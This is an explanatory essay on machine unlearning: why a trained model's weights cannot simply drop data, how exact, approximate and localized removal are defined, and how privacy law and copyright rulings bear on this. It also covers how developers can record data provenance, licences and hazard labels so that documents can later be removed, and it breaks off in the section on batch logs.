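# Designing AI training so that data can be removed later

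## Why a trained model cannot simply delete data

Machine unlearning is research on removing training data, or its effects, from a model. It began as a response to privacy law, after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company erase their personal data and researchers asked what that should mean for a model trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces how the goal then widened to copyright and safety. Most methods work on a finished model, but others change the training itself so that a developer can later remove data with little computation and, in some designs, exactly.

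Suppose a developer receives three removal requests for the same language model. A woman discovers that her old posts to a patients' forum were in the training data and wants them removed. A newspaper publisher wants to remove its archive of forty years of articles, many of which other sites have copied or quoted. The developer's own safety team wants detailed virology knowledge removed from the public version but kept available to a vetted biosecurity laboratory.

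A developer can find and delete entries in a database, but a model has no entries to delete. Wiping the training files from the developer's own disks doesn't change the weights already computed from them. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker can probe such a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The data's influence is hard to remove from the weights because of how training produces them.

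### How training builds a model

A language model is a very large function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "My cat likes playing with the", which the training text continues with "ball". The lower the probability the model gave to "ball", the higher its loss.

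Training reduces the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and computes the gradient, which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights, then moves each of them a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

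$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small models with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens, over 9,536 steps with a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens each. At each step, the optimizer combines the gradients of all 256 rows into a single update that changes practically every weight, so no document is stored in its own separate set of weights.

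Most language models train with an optimizer called Adam, or its variant AdamW, which also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state, and each document continues to affect them after its batch has been processed, though the effect fades. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) points out that two models with equal weights but different averages can learn differently from the next batch. Resuming a run exactly from a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, therefore requires the optimizer state from that same point.

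Removing the deleted data's influence from the weights alone may not be enough if training will continue. In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) tested this on small convex problems with L-BFGS, an optimizer that stores a short history of recent steps. Correcting the weights but not the history left most of the later deviation from training without the deleted data. Replaying a long enough stretch of training without that data recovered both the weights and the history. Stewart did not test Adam or a language model, so the size of the problem in those cases is unknown.

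Training also runs in stages, each starting from the weights the last one left. Pretraining, the long stage, uses general text, and fine-tuning follows on much smaller sets of instructions, worked answers and human preferences. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI: 5.93 trillion in pretraining, another 150 billion in a transitional phase, and 45 billion in fine-tuning. The woman's forum posts and the publisher's archive would most likely have entered during pretraining, and all later training would have built on the resulting weights.

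### Why subtracting an update fails

Logging each update and then undoing the ones that came from the unwanted document does not work, even in a model with a single weight.

Let the weight start at 0, and let the model train on a news story, then the forum post, then a recipe. Each document has a value of the weight at which its loss is lowest: 4 for the news story, 10 for the forum post and 2 for the recipe. Each step moves the weight half of the distance to that value. (This is ordinary gradient descent with a loss of half the squared distance and a learning rate of 0.5.)

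| | Start | After news story | After forum post | After recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all three | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Trained without the forum post | 0 | 2 | (skipped) | 2 |

The log shows that the forum post added 4 to the weight. Subtracting 4 from the final weight gives 0, but training without the post gives 2. With the post, the weight was 6 before training on the recipe, which lowered it by 2. Without the post, the weight would have been 2, and the recipe would not have changed it. Subtracting 4 therefore removes the post's own update but not the recipe's decrease of 2, which happened only because of the post.

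In a model this simple, the developer could work out the right correction. Each later step halves the post's contribution, so after one more step the 4 has shrunk to 2, and the developer would subtract 2. In a network, each step instead multiplies the contribution by a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For the small models of Speck and Shepard, this matrix would have about fifteen quadrillion entries, and it changes at every step because it depends on the batch and the current weights.

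Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out the general case. They approximated the final weights as

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i(w_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

The first sum holds the gradient of each batch, taken at the starting weights. The order of the batches does not affect this sum, and a developer can undo one document's share by adding its gradients back. The terms $f(i)$ capture how earlier updates change later gradients. Each multiplies the second derivatives of the loss on batch $i$ by the combined effect of all earlier batches, including the earlier $f$ terms, so a document that appears once affects the terms of all later batches. Thudi and colleagues found that computing one document's part of even the largest of these terms takes at least as much computation as the whole training run when batches hold a single document, and $1/b$ as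 much when they hold $b$. With 256 rows to a batch, that seems manageable for one forum post, but removing a few hundred articles would take about as much computation as a full run, and the result would still be an approximation.

Graves and colleagues had proposed the log-and-subtract method a year earlier, under the name amnesiac unlearning. They noted this same flaw, that a model trained on three batches with the middle one undone differs from a model trained only on the other two. Their method also subtracts whole batches, including rows that did not need to be removed. On small image classifiers, subtracting a few batches did little harm to accuracy, but after subtracting more, the model needed some further training to recover. The method can work as a rough repair, but it does not produce the model that would have existed without the data.

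In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how far the effects of a small change carry through a network's later training. They made two copies of a network partway through training, disturbed one slightly, and trained both on identical data in identical order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change later in training was not.

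Speck and Shepard ran the experiment with text, training pairs of models that were bit-for-bit identical for 199 steps. At step 200, they replaced one row of one model's batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, the distance between the two sets of weights was 0.4% of the distance between models trained from different random starting points. By the end of training, it was 44%. Yet the two models hardly differed in behaviour. Fifty steps after the swap, a model trained on a given passage assigned that passage's tokens about 4% more probability than a model trained on another passage in its place. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect that difference, though for one of the two passages they tested, the final measurement was too imprecise to detect an effect of the original size.

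A passage of random keyboard characters moved the weights about as far as fluent prose did. So the 44% mostly reflects how later training responded to a small change in the weights, and it holds little information about what the passage said. Subtraction therefore has no realistic chance of reproducing the retrained weights, and the distance between weights is a poor test of whether a removal worked. The result may be mildly good news for the woman with the forum posts, since text that a model trains on once, early on, can leave very little behind. But the experiment used one small model and a single exposure, so it does not cover a newspaper archive with thousands of copies and quotations around the web.

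### Retraining from scratch as the reference

The undisputed way to remove data is to discard the model and train a new one on the retained data, which is everything in the training data except the forget set (the data to be removed). *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on this method. Removal succeeds if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models that never trained on the forget set. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The starting weights are random, the batch order usually is too, and parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order, so two runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights.

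Even the reference, "the model trained without the data," could mean several different models until someone specifies the training run. When a document is removed, the developer can leave its slot in the batch empty or move the later documents up to fill it. Abdullah X tried both on a model with 160 million weights, and the two methods produced different final weights in all four deletions tested.

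Retraining also has a limit that matters for the safety team, because a model can still learn much of what the deleted documents contained from the ones that remain. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and still have a model that draws something very like him. Virology is harder still, because the knowledge is spread over many texts and nobody has a complete list of them.

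The main objection to retraining a model without the data is cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which comes to roughly $2.75 million at rental prices, and the largest commercial models are much larger. Nine of those days went on the stages after pretraining. A retrained base model would need these stages again, because the original fine-tuning started from the old weights.

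A developer might be able to afford one such run, but requests keep arriving. Collecting them and retraining once a quarter still means paying for four full runs a year, and people wait up to three months. The virology request also multiplies the cost, because it requires two models at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that serving $N$ different sets of capabilities by filtering the data means training and deploying $N$ separate models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the cost of doing this for frontier models prohibitive.

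### Adapters and mixture-of-experts models

Two common designs already divide a model's weights into parts, and several removal methods build on them.

An adapter is a small set of weights that a developer adds to a frozen model and then trains. In LoRA, the most common kind, a layer that used to compute $W_0x$ computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $W_0$ stays fixed and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices (Lizzo and Heck, 2026, *Unlearning in LLMs*). If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model, including anything that model had already learned.

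Some or all layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks which experts process each token. The router learns how to choose during training, and ordinary training does not tie any expert to a particular source of data. Deleting an expert would therefore slightly damage many of the model's abilities without cleanly removing any document.

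### Two ways to avoid a full retrain

In approximate unlearning, a developer edits a finished model's weights until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data to be removed, called the forget set. This takes little compute, but the result depends on the order in which the model was trained on its data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each, using only gradients from the forget set. Forgetting was generally slowest when the forget set had come last in training, and the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% between orders. An unlearning method that ignores training order therefore cannot make every one of those models match the result of retraining without the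 forget set. The paper leaves open whether this limit also applies when the method can use the retained data, or when the developer prepared for removal during training.

The other way is to prepare by limiting in advance what each item can influence. In the toy example, a developer who had saved the weight at 2, just before the forum post, could have continued training from there on the recipe and reached exactly the right answer. A developer who had given the post its own weight could have deleted that weight and left the other unchanged. Lizzo and Heck write that checkpointing and splitting the data are impractical once a model has finished training, so a developer who wants to use them has to decide before training starts.

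## Deciding what must go and what counts as removed

Before choosing a removal method, a developer has to decide what must be removed and what result would count as removal. These decisions rule out many methods before cost is considered. If a court forbids storing a song in the model's weights, filtering the model's outputs is not enough. If the safety team wants to remove knowledge of virology but cannot list the documents the model learned it from, a method that retrains the model without those documents won't work.

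### The three requests compared

| | Patient-forum posts | Newspaper archive | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Scattered records about one person | One source, plus copies and quotations on other sites | A body of knowledge with no complete list of documents |
| Number of requests | Many, arriving one at a time | Few, but each can cover thousands of documents | Few, and mostly foreseeable |
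| Deadline | One month in the EU, 45 days in California | Whatever a court or contract sets | The release date |
| Who has to accept the result | The woman and a data protection regulator | The publisher, perhaps a judge | The safety team and outside testers |

Even the woman's request, which looks the simplest, requires somebody to find her posts. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers rarely organise training data by the person it concerns. They also ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background. Forum replies that quote the woman raise the same question. Under the GDPR a company must respond within a month, according to Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing*, but Olmo 3's larger model took 56 days to train. California allows an extension to 90 days.

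The publisher can name its source exactly, but it has more trouble with copies, some of which other sites may have made lawfully as quotation or commentary.

The safety team could still draw up a partial list for virology, but the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a forget set chosen for convenience can miss some of the documents that contributed to what the model learned.

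### Definitions of removal

Exact removal means that the result matches a specified training run that never used the forget set. With $F$ for the forget set, $R$ for the retained data and $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution of models that a procedure can produce, the definition by Bourtoule and colleagues reads

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{train on } R \cup F,\ \text{then remove } F) = \mathcal{L}(\text{train on } R)$$

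Two runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights, and runs on different data can in principle end with identical ones. Nobody can therefore confirm the equation by inspecting one finished model, so the evidence has to be the procedure that produced it. Bourtoule and colleagues also explain why differential privacy, a way of training that caps how much any single record can change the model, falls short. The cap must be above zero for the model to learn at all, so a record can still have some influence.

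Abdullah X defines exactness for a single run instead. The original run keeps a trace, which is a record of the items in each batch, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the optimizer updated the weights. The counterfactual run follows the same trace but puts a blank with zero weight wherever a forgotten item stood. If $S_T$ is the final state, meaning the weights $\theta_T$ together with the optimizer state $\Omega_T$, removal is exact when

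$$S_T^{\text{after removal}} = S_T^{-F,\,\text{trace}}$$

in every bit. Two files are either identical or not, so this is much easier to check than a match between distributions. It is also narrower, since it concerns one declared program on one pinned combination of hardware and software, and it is open only to a developer who kept the trace from the start and has a suitable checkpoint to replay from.

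Approximate unlearning relaxes the match. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write $\Theta'$ for the edited model and $\Theta_R$ for one retrained on the retained data, and require

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where Dist is some measure of distance and $\tau$ a tolerance. One common choice, borrowed from differential privacy, bounds the probability of any set $A$ of possible models:

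$$\Pr[\Theta' \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in A] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with proofs of this kind were built for classifiers and similar models, and do not carry over directly to generative ones. For a large language model, "approximate" therefore usually means that somebody ran some tests.

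Localized removal steers knowledge into designated parameters during training and deletes them later. If $\theta_m$ stands for those parameters and $\theta_c$ for all the others, deletion is simply

$$(\theta_c,\ \theta_m) \longrightarrow (\theta_c,\ 0)$$

This formula does not guarantee that $\theta_c$ is free of the forget set's influence. Even if every update from the forget set went into $\theta_m$, that module may have been active while the model trained on other text, which would have changed the model's predictions and therefore the later updates to $\theta_c$. The recipe's update in the toy example depended on the forum post in this way. If the developer froze $\theta_c$ before the forget set arrived and never trained it on that data, deleting $\theta_m$ removes the forget set's influence exactly. Otherwise, the evidence that deletion works has to come from experiments.

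Behavioural suppression is a condition on outputs alone. The developer picks a set of prompts $Q$ and a score $s$ for how much unwanted content each answer contains, and requires

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s(\theta', q) \le \tau$$

A developer can satisfy this condition by training the model to refuse, scrambling its internal representations of a topic, or overwriting a fact with a false one. If $s$ applies to the whole system, a filter can satisfy the condition without changing the weights. The condition doesn't involve training data or a retrained model, and a developer who chooses lenient prompts can meet it with very little effort.

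### Why "the model trained without this data" names no single model

Abdullah X's experiments showed that leaving a deleted document's slot empty and closing the gap lead to different weights. The weights also depend on how the training program combines the losses. If it averages them and one row is removed from a batch of 256, it divides by 255 instead, and each remaining row has about 0.4% more effect on the update. Abdullah X sums the losses, so the other rows' contributions don't change. A large deletion request can also remove every row in a step. The developer can then skip the step or run the optimizer with a gradient of zero, but AdamW can change the weights even with a zero gradient, because it uses stored averages and shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

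None of these choices is the correct one. Comparing distributions accounts for differences between random seeds, but the developer still has to specify which training procedure defines the distribution, including whether the learning-rate schedule gets shorter when the data does. It makes sense to write these rules down before the first request arrives, because a developer who picks the reference run afterwards can pick whichever one is easiest to match.

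When full retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute reference, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training or a retraining study on a smaller model. They ask the developer to state what the substitute approximates and where it falls short. For instance, a checkpoint from before the publisher's archive entered training contains nothing learned from the archive, but it also lacks everything the model later learned from other sources.

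### Why exact removal can leave the hazard in place

Like retraining, exact methods don't remove knowledge that a model can learn from the retained data. If that data can teach a model how to culture a dangerous virus, the model keeps that knowledge even though the method meets the definition of exact removal.

Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model with no knowledge of chemistry. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason from it. In one experiment they cite, unlearning had removed a model's answers about biohazards, but researchers recovered them by training the model further on harmless, unrelated text.

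CommonCanvas, an image model that Bogen and colleagues describe, is an example of the Spider-Man problem. Its developers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World. The model still produces something recognisable when prompted for "Mickey Mouse". Removing data for privacy can fail in a similar way if the model infers a person's health from her address and the records of people like her.

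Bogen and colleagues generalise from such cases, arguing that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals and that achieving one doesn't achieve the other. Data may remain in a model after its outputs are suppressed, and a model retrained without the data may still produce something close to it. Even full control over the outputs wouldn't determine how people use them. Both approaches can also unintentionally damage the model's other abilities. A filter has to recognise what it blocks, such as Mickey Mouse. To keep the woman's details out of the outputs, the developer might therefore have to store them in the filter, even though she wanted them removed.

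Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and advise regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts. Their argument is convincing against anyone who deletes a list of documents and declares a hazard gone. It applies less to localized removal, because they discuss methods that retrain without listed data and methods that control outputs, but not designs that collect a whole topic in its own module during training. How well those designs work has to be tested, and a user can still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

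### The proposal to reserve the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use "machine unlearning" only for removing a precisely specified set of training data, with the result judged against a model retrained without that data. They would call refusal training, fact editing and topic suppression by those names instead. Current usage is much looser. Lizzo and Heck, for example, also use the term for a method that subtracts a second model's predictions from the first's during text generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

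Yoon and colleagues mainly object that many papers count an unlearning method as successful when the model stops giving the reference answer, even though a model that had never trained on the data might still guess partly right. If less overlap with the right answer counts as better unlearning, a model that refuses every question scores best, although it behaves nothing like a model retrained without the data. TOFU, a test built on invented authors, originally included a comparison with a retrained model, but they name later papers that left it out. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, has no defined set of data to forget and measures how far a capability has dropped.

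Under the stricter definition, removing data can require making a model worse at a general skill. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model became better at mathematics in general. If the model only refused to reproduce those solutions, it would keep that improvement. If a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to be worse too. Similarly, a model trained on the publisher's archive may have learned things well beyond the articles themselves, and a developer who preserves those abilities has not removed the archive's influence.

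Critics can object that nobody will retrain a frontier model just to have a reference. Yoon and colleagues answer that an expensive standard is still a distinct standard, and that a developer who cannot meet it should name a substitute or make a weaker claim. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, if each qualifier came with its own evidence. This concession seems right, and it makes the choice of word less important than the requirement that anyone claiming a removal name the model they are comparing with. For the woman and the publisher, such a model exists, at least in principle. The safety team instead wants hazardous ability to be low, whatever the retained data would have taught, and it should judge a method by that.

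### What data protection law requires of weights

Article 17 of the GDPR, the basis for erasure requests, requires a company to act "without undue delay". *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains the exceptions, which include freedom of expression, legal obligations and public health. Bogen and colleagues describe Article 17's application to trained models as still under debate.

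The fullest official answer comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a developer cannot assume that a model trained on such data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data of anyone in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should decide this case by case. The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully, but a regulator can still take action over the training.

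The Board also said that a regulator can respond to unlawful training by imposing a fine, temporarily restricting the processing or ordering the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. Proportionality depends partly on technical and financial feasibility and the volume of data. So a developer who has prepared for removal might be able to argue that deleting the whole model would be disproportionate, though the Board did not say so.

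The opinion only gives guidance to regulators, and commentators sometimes overstate it. The law firm CMS, in its *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists retraining among the measures a regulator might order. The Board mentioned retraining as something a developer could do, which a regulator may then weigh when judging whether a harsher order is proportionate. It mentioned unlearning only among voluntary safeguards that go beyond a company's legal duties, and did not decide whether unlearning satisfies an Article 17 request. The opinion dates from December 2024, so a developer relying on it should check for later changes to the GDPR.

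The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and made companies delete models. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, required the company to delete face-recognition models it had built with its users' photographs. In a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected unlawfully from children. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Both cases were settled, so no court had to rule on a contested demand to destroy a model, and neither case involved a general-purpose language model. Both settlements covered whole models and algorithms. Bogen and colleagues suggest that unlearning could in principle be a narrower alternative, but neither settlement included that option.

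### Whether weights hold a copy

Courts hearing copyright cases disagree about what a model's weights contain. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. The court found on the evidence that the weights had never stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). An appeal was pending in February 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026).

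The same month, a Munich court decided the opposite about song lyrics in OpenAI's models, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Smackdown by a German Court Hints at What's Next* reports that OpenAI must stop storing and outputting the lyrics and disclose how it used them. The ruling was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The courts may have disagreed partly because GEMA could show the model outputting lyrics.

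The Munich court went into more detail on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Conventus Law gives a full account. Suno had trained its model on millions of recordings, and the case concerned six songs. Suno argued that the model's weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA claimed only that they held these six songs, and that models retain the works that appear most often in their training data. (This fits Speck and Shepard's finding that the effect of a single early exposure can fade until they could no longer detect it.) It was enough that the weights had taken over part of a song's content, beyond the general patterns a model learns, even if the copy was not exact.

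GEMA proved this by giving the model lyrics, a title and a style but no melody, and repeating each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Since the lyrics alone did not determine the tune, the court concluded that a matching melody had to come from the model. It required only one such output per song.

The court prohibited Suno from reproducing the six songs in training, holding them in a model in Germany, offering that model there and delivering outputs that contain them. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports a penalty of €250,000 per breach. The prohibition on holding the songs is separate from the one on outputs, so we can infer that an output filter alone would probably not be enough to comply. GEMA had asked for an injunction, information and damages, and the court did not order Suno to destroy the model. The judgment was open to appeal.

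American courts have so far ruled mostly on training, not on what the weights contain. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy a model. Another judge found that Meta's training on books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that thirteen authors have asked for permission to appeal. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup but stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

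US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing articles. If a US court found that a model's weights were an infringing copy, the publisher could ask for the model's destruction, and the developer would want to show that it could remove the archive alone. No ruling or settlement described here has tested this. The Munich court did not specify how Suno should remove the songs from its weights, and it left to enforcement whether the injunction covers versions later than v3.5 and v4.

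## Recording what data went where

If the newspaper publisher asks the developer to remove a single investigative article, the developer has to find every copy in the training data, the training steps that used those copies, and every model built from the trained model. Most of this information is easy to record during training but very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Identifiers and sources

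Each document needs an identifier that stays the same from collection to training. An arbitrary number assigned at collection is safer than a web address, a row number or a hash (a short code computed from the text). Pages move, and several addresses can lead to the same text. Row numbers change when somebody reshuffles the dataset, and a hash changes when a cleaning script deletes a menu from the page. The address and hash are still worth storing beside the number. Data preparation also cuts long documents into pieces and packs short ones together, so the record has to show which parts of which training rows each document filled.

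An identifier can itself be personal data. If the identifiers on the woman's forum posts include her user name, the developer still holds information about her after deleting the posts. Abdullah X suggests using pseudonymous markers made with a secret key instead.

The record should also name each document's author, publisher and site. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) designed a model with removable sources. They note that copyright requests might call for sources defined by publisher or author, while privacy requests may need single documents. Their design can remove only sources defined before training, and they call requests that match none of these sources an open problem. A developer who records every document separately can at least wait until training starts to decide how to define the sources.

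### Licences

Copying the licence label from a hosting site is not enough, because the label is often missing or wrong. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to their creators. On GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code, models and data, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. Searching the original papers and repositories cut that share to 30%. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

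Three years later the labels were still unreliable. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that 62.3% included something with no declared licence. Share-alike terms, which require derived works to keep the same conditions, survived to the application in 4.7% of the chains that started with them, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. The audit compared labels, so a missing one does not prove that anyone broke a licence. Labels can also be badly wrong. Books3, which contains 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence. A developer should therefore record where the licence information came from and who checked it. Checking the most popular datasets by hand would help a lot, since a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the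 cases where a model with a definite licence had trained on unlicensed data.

Even these figures come from the better-documented models. Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models that name their training datasets, and just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face do.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies list the names of large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. The publisher might find its own domain in such a list, but it could not learn whether a particular article was in the data. A small site that reprinted the article would probably fall below the cut-off. The developer needs a much more detailed record for its own use.

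### Hazard labels

The developer can't use publisher or author to find the documents covered by the virology request, so it has to label documents by content. With billions of documents, this means using a classifier, a model that scores how hazardous each document is.

Suppose a million documents include 1,000 hazardous ones, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and it misses 50. The misses are the bigger problem, even though more than nine in ten flags are wrong. A false alarm puts a harmless page among the data to be removed, but other pages usually contain the same information, and the developer can measure any loss of ability before release. A missed document influences the weights the developer intends to keep, and deleting everything flagged leaves that influence in place, though some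 modular designs can absorb part of it.

The documents a classifier misses are also unlikely to be a random sample. A classifier trained on English research abstracts may fail on Russian papers, on tables, or on one dangerous methods paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless thesis. If it misses a whole class of documents, the model may learn a complete procedure from them. Other errors come from the people or models that labeled the classifier's training examples, who can disagree about whether a vaccine protocol is hazardous. A classifier that scores one document at a time also cannot detect documents that are harmless alone but hazardous together.

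Random sampling is a poor way to find hazardous documents that the classifier missed. In the example, about one unflagged document in 20,000 is hazardous, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will most likely find none and may conclude that the labels are complete. Developers can check better by planting known hazardous documents of many kinds and counting how many the classifier catches, or by reviewing the documents that scored just below the threshold. The record should include each document's score and the classifier version as well as the yes-or-no label, so that the developer can lower the threshold before the next training run.

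### Finding the copies of one article

Suppose the training data contains the publisher's article at its original web address, twelve syndicated copies on other newspapers' sites, and a German translation. Seven of the syndicated copies are word for word, three have a new opening and some cuts, and two keep only a quarter of the text. The developer has also used a language model to write forty questions and answers from the article for fine-tuning.

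A lookup by web address finds only the original. If the developer had already removed duplicates and kept another site's copy, the lookup would find nothing. Comparing hashes of the cleaned text finds the seven exact copies, provided the cleaning removed every site's menus and captions.

Near-duplicate search allows for edits. It splits each text into short overlapping runs of words and computes the Jaccard similarity, the share of runs that two texts $A$ and $B$ have in common:

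$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the article has 800 different runs, an edited copy that keeps 700 of them and adds 60 new ones scores $700/860 \approx 0.81$, just above a threshold of 0.8. A copy that keeps 200 and adds nothing scores $200/800 = 0.25$, so the search misses it. Dividing by the size of the smaller text instead gives $200/200 = 1$ and catches the shortened copy, but it also catches any page that consists of a single lawful quotation from the article.

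| Items | Cheapest search that finds them |
|---|---|
| Original page | Web address |
| 7 exact copies | Hash of the cleaned text |
| 3 edited copies | Jaccard similarity |
| 2 shortened copies | Overlap with the smaller text |
| German translation | Search by meaning across languages, then a human check |
| 40 questions and answers | Identifier of the parent document, stored when the model wrote them |

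The translation shares almost no runs of words with the original. A search by meaning can return it, but will also return other newspapers' independent reports of the same events. The questions are harder still to trace, because each may contain only one fact. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, met the same difficulty with program code. They searched for exact copies and copies with changed names, but left out looser resemblances because a loosely similar fragment might derive from one source or many.

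After finding the copies, the developer should give them a shared cluster number, preferably before training. In the design by Ghosal and colleagues, facts that appear in several articles survive the removal of any one of them. That is right for facts that several newspapers reported independently. But if the twelve copies carry twelve different source labels, the article's exclusive details are also treated as shared knowledge, and removing the publisher's source leaves them in the model. The cluster number does not establish who owns the text, since the article may include paragraphs that every newspaper bought from the same agency.

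### Tracing an output back to the data

Sometimes the publisher has no list of copies, only a model's answer that repeats its text. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the Allen Institute's open models, searches for such text in 3.16 billion training documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For each answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passages that occur verbatim in the data, keeps those made of the rarest words, and retrieves documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

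A language model rated the first document's relevance to the answer at 1.82 out of 3 on average, and the top five documents' at 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as proof that the document caused the output. The tool retrieves at most ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more. If a sentence appeared in the original and all twelve copies, the tool would retrieve at most ten of the thirteen, so a developer removing the data would need to query the index for the full list.

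Exact matching also fails when the model changes a few words. Gurioli and colleagues pick the 100 snippets most similar in meaning, then rank them by fingerprints, which are selected hashes of short runs of characters. When some names were changed and fragments had at least 60 tokens, this ranked the true source up to 5.4% better than fingerprints alone. They tested it on up to 100,000 code snippets, so we don't know how well it would find paraphrased news in billions of documents.

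### Batches and checkpoints

The next part of the record is a log of which items went into each batch. In the runs by Abdullah X, this log was between 0.019% and 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint.

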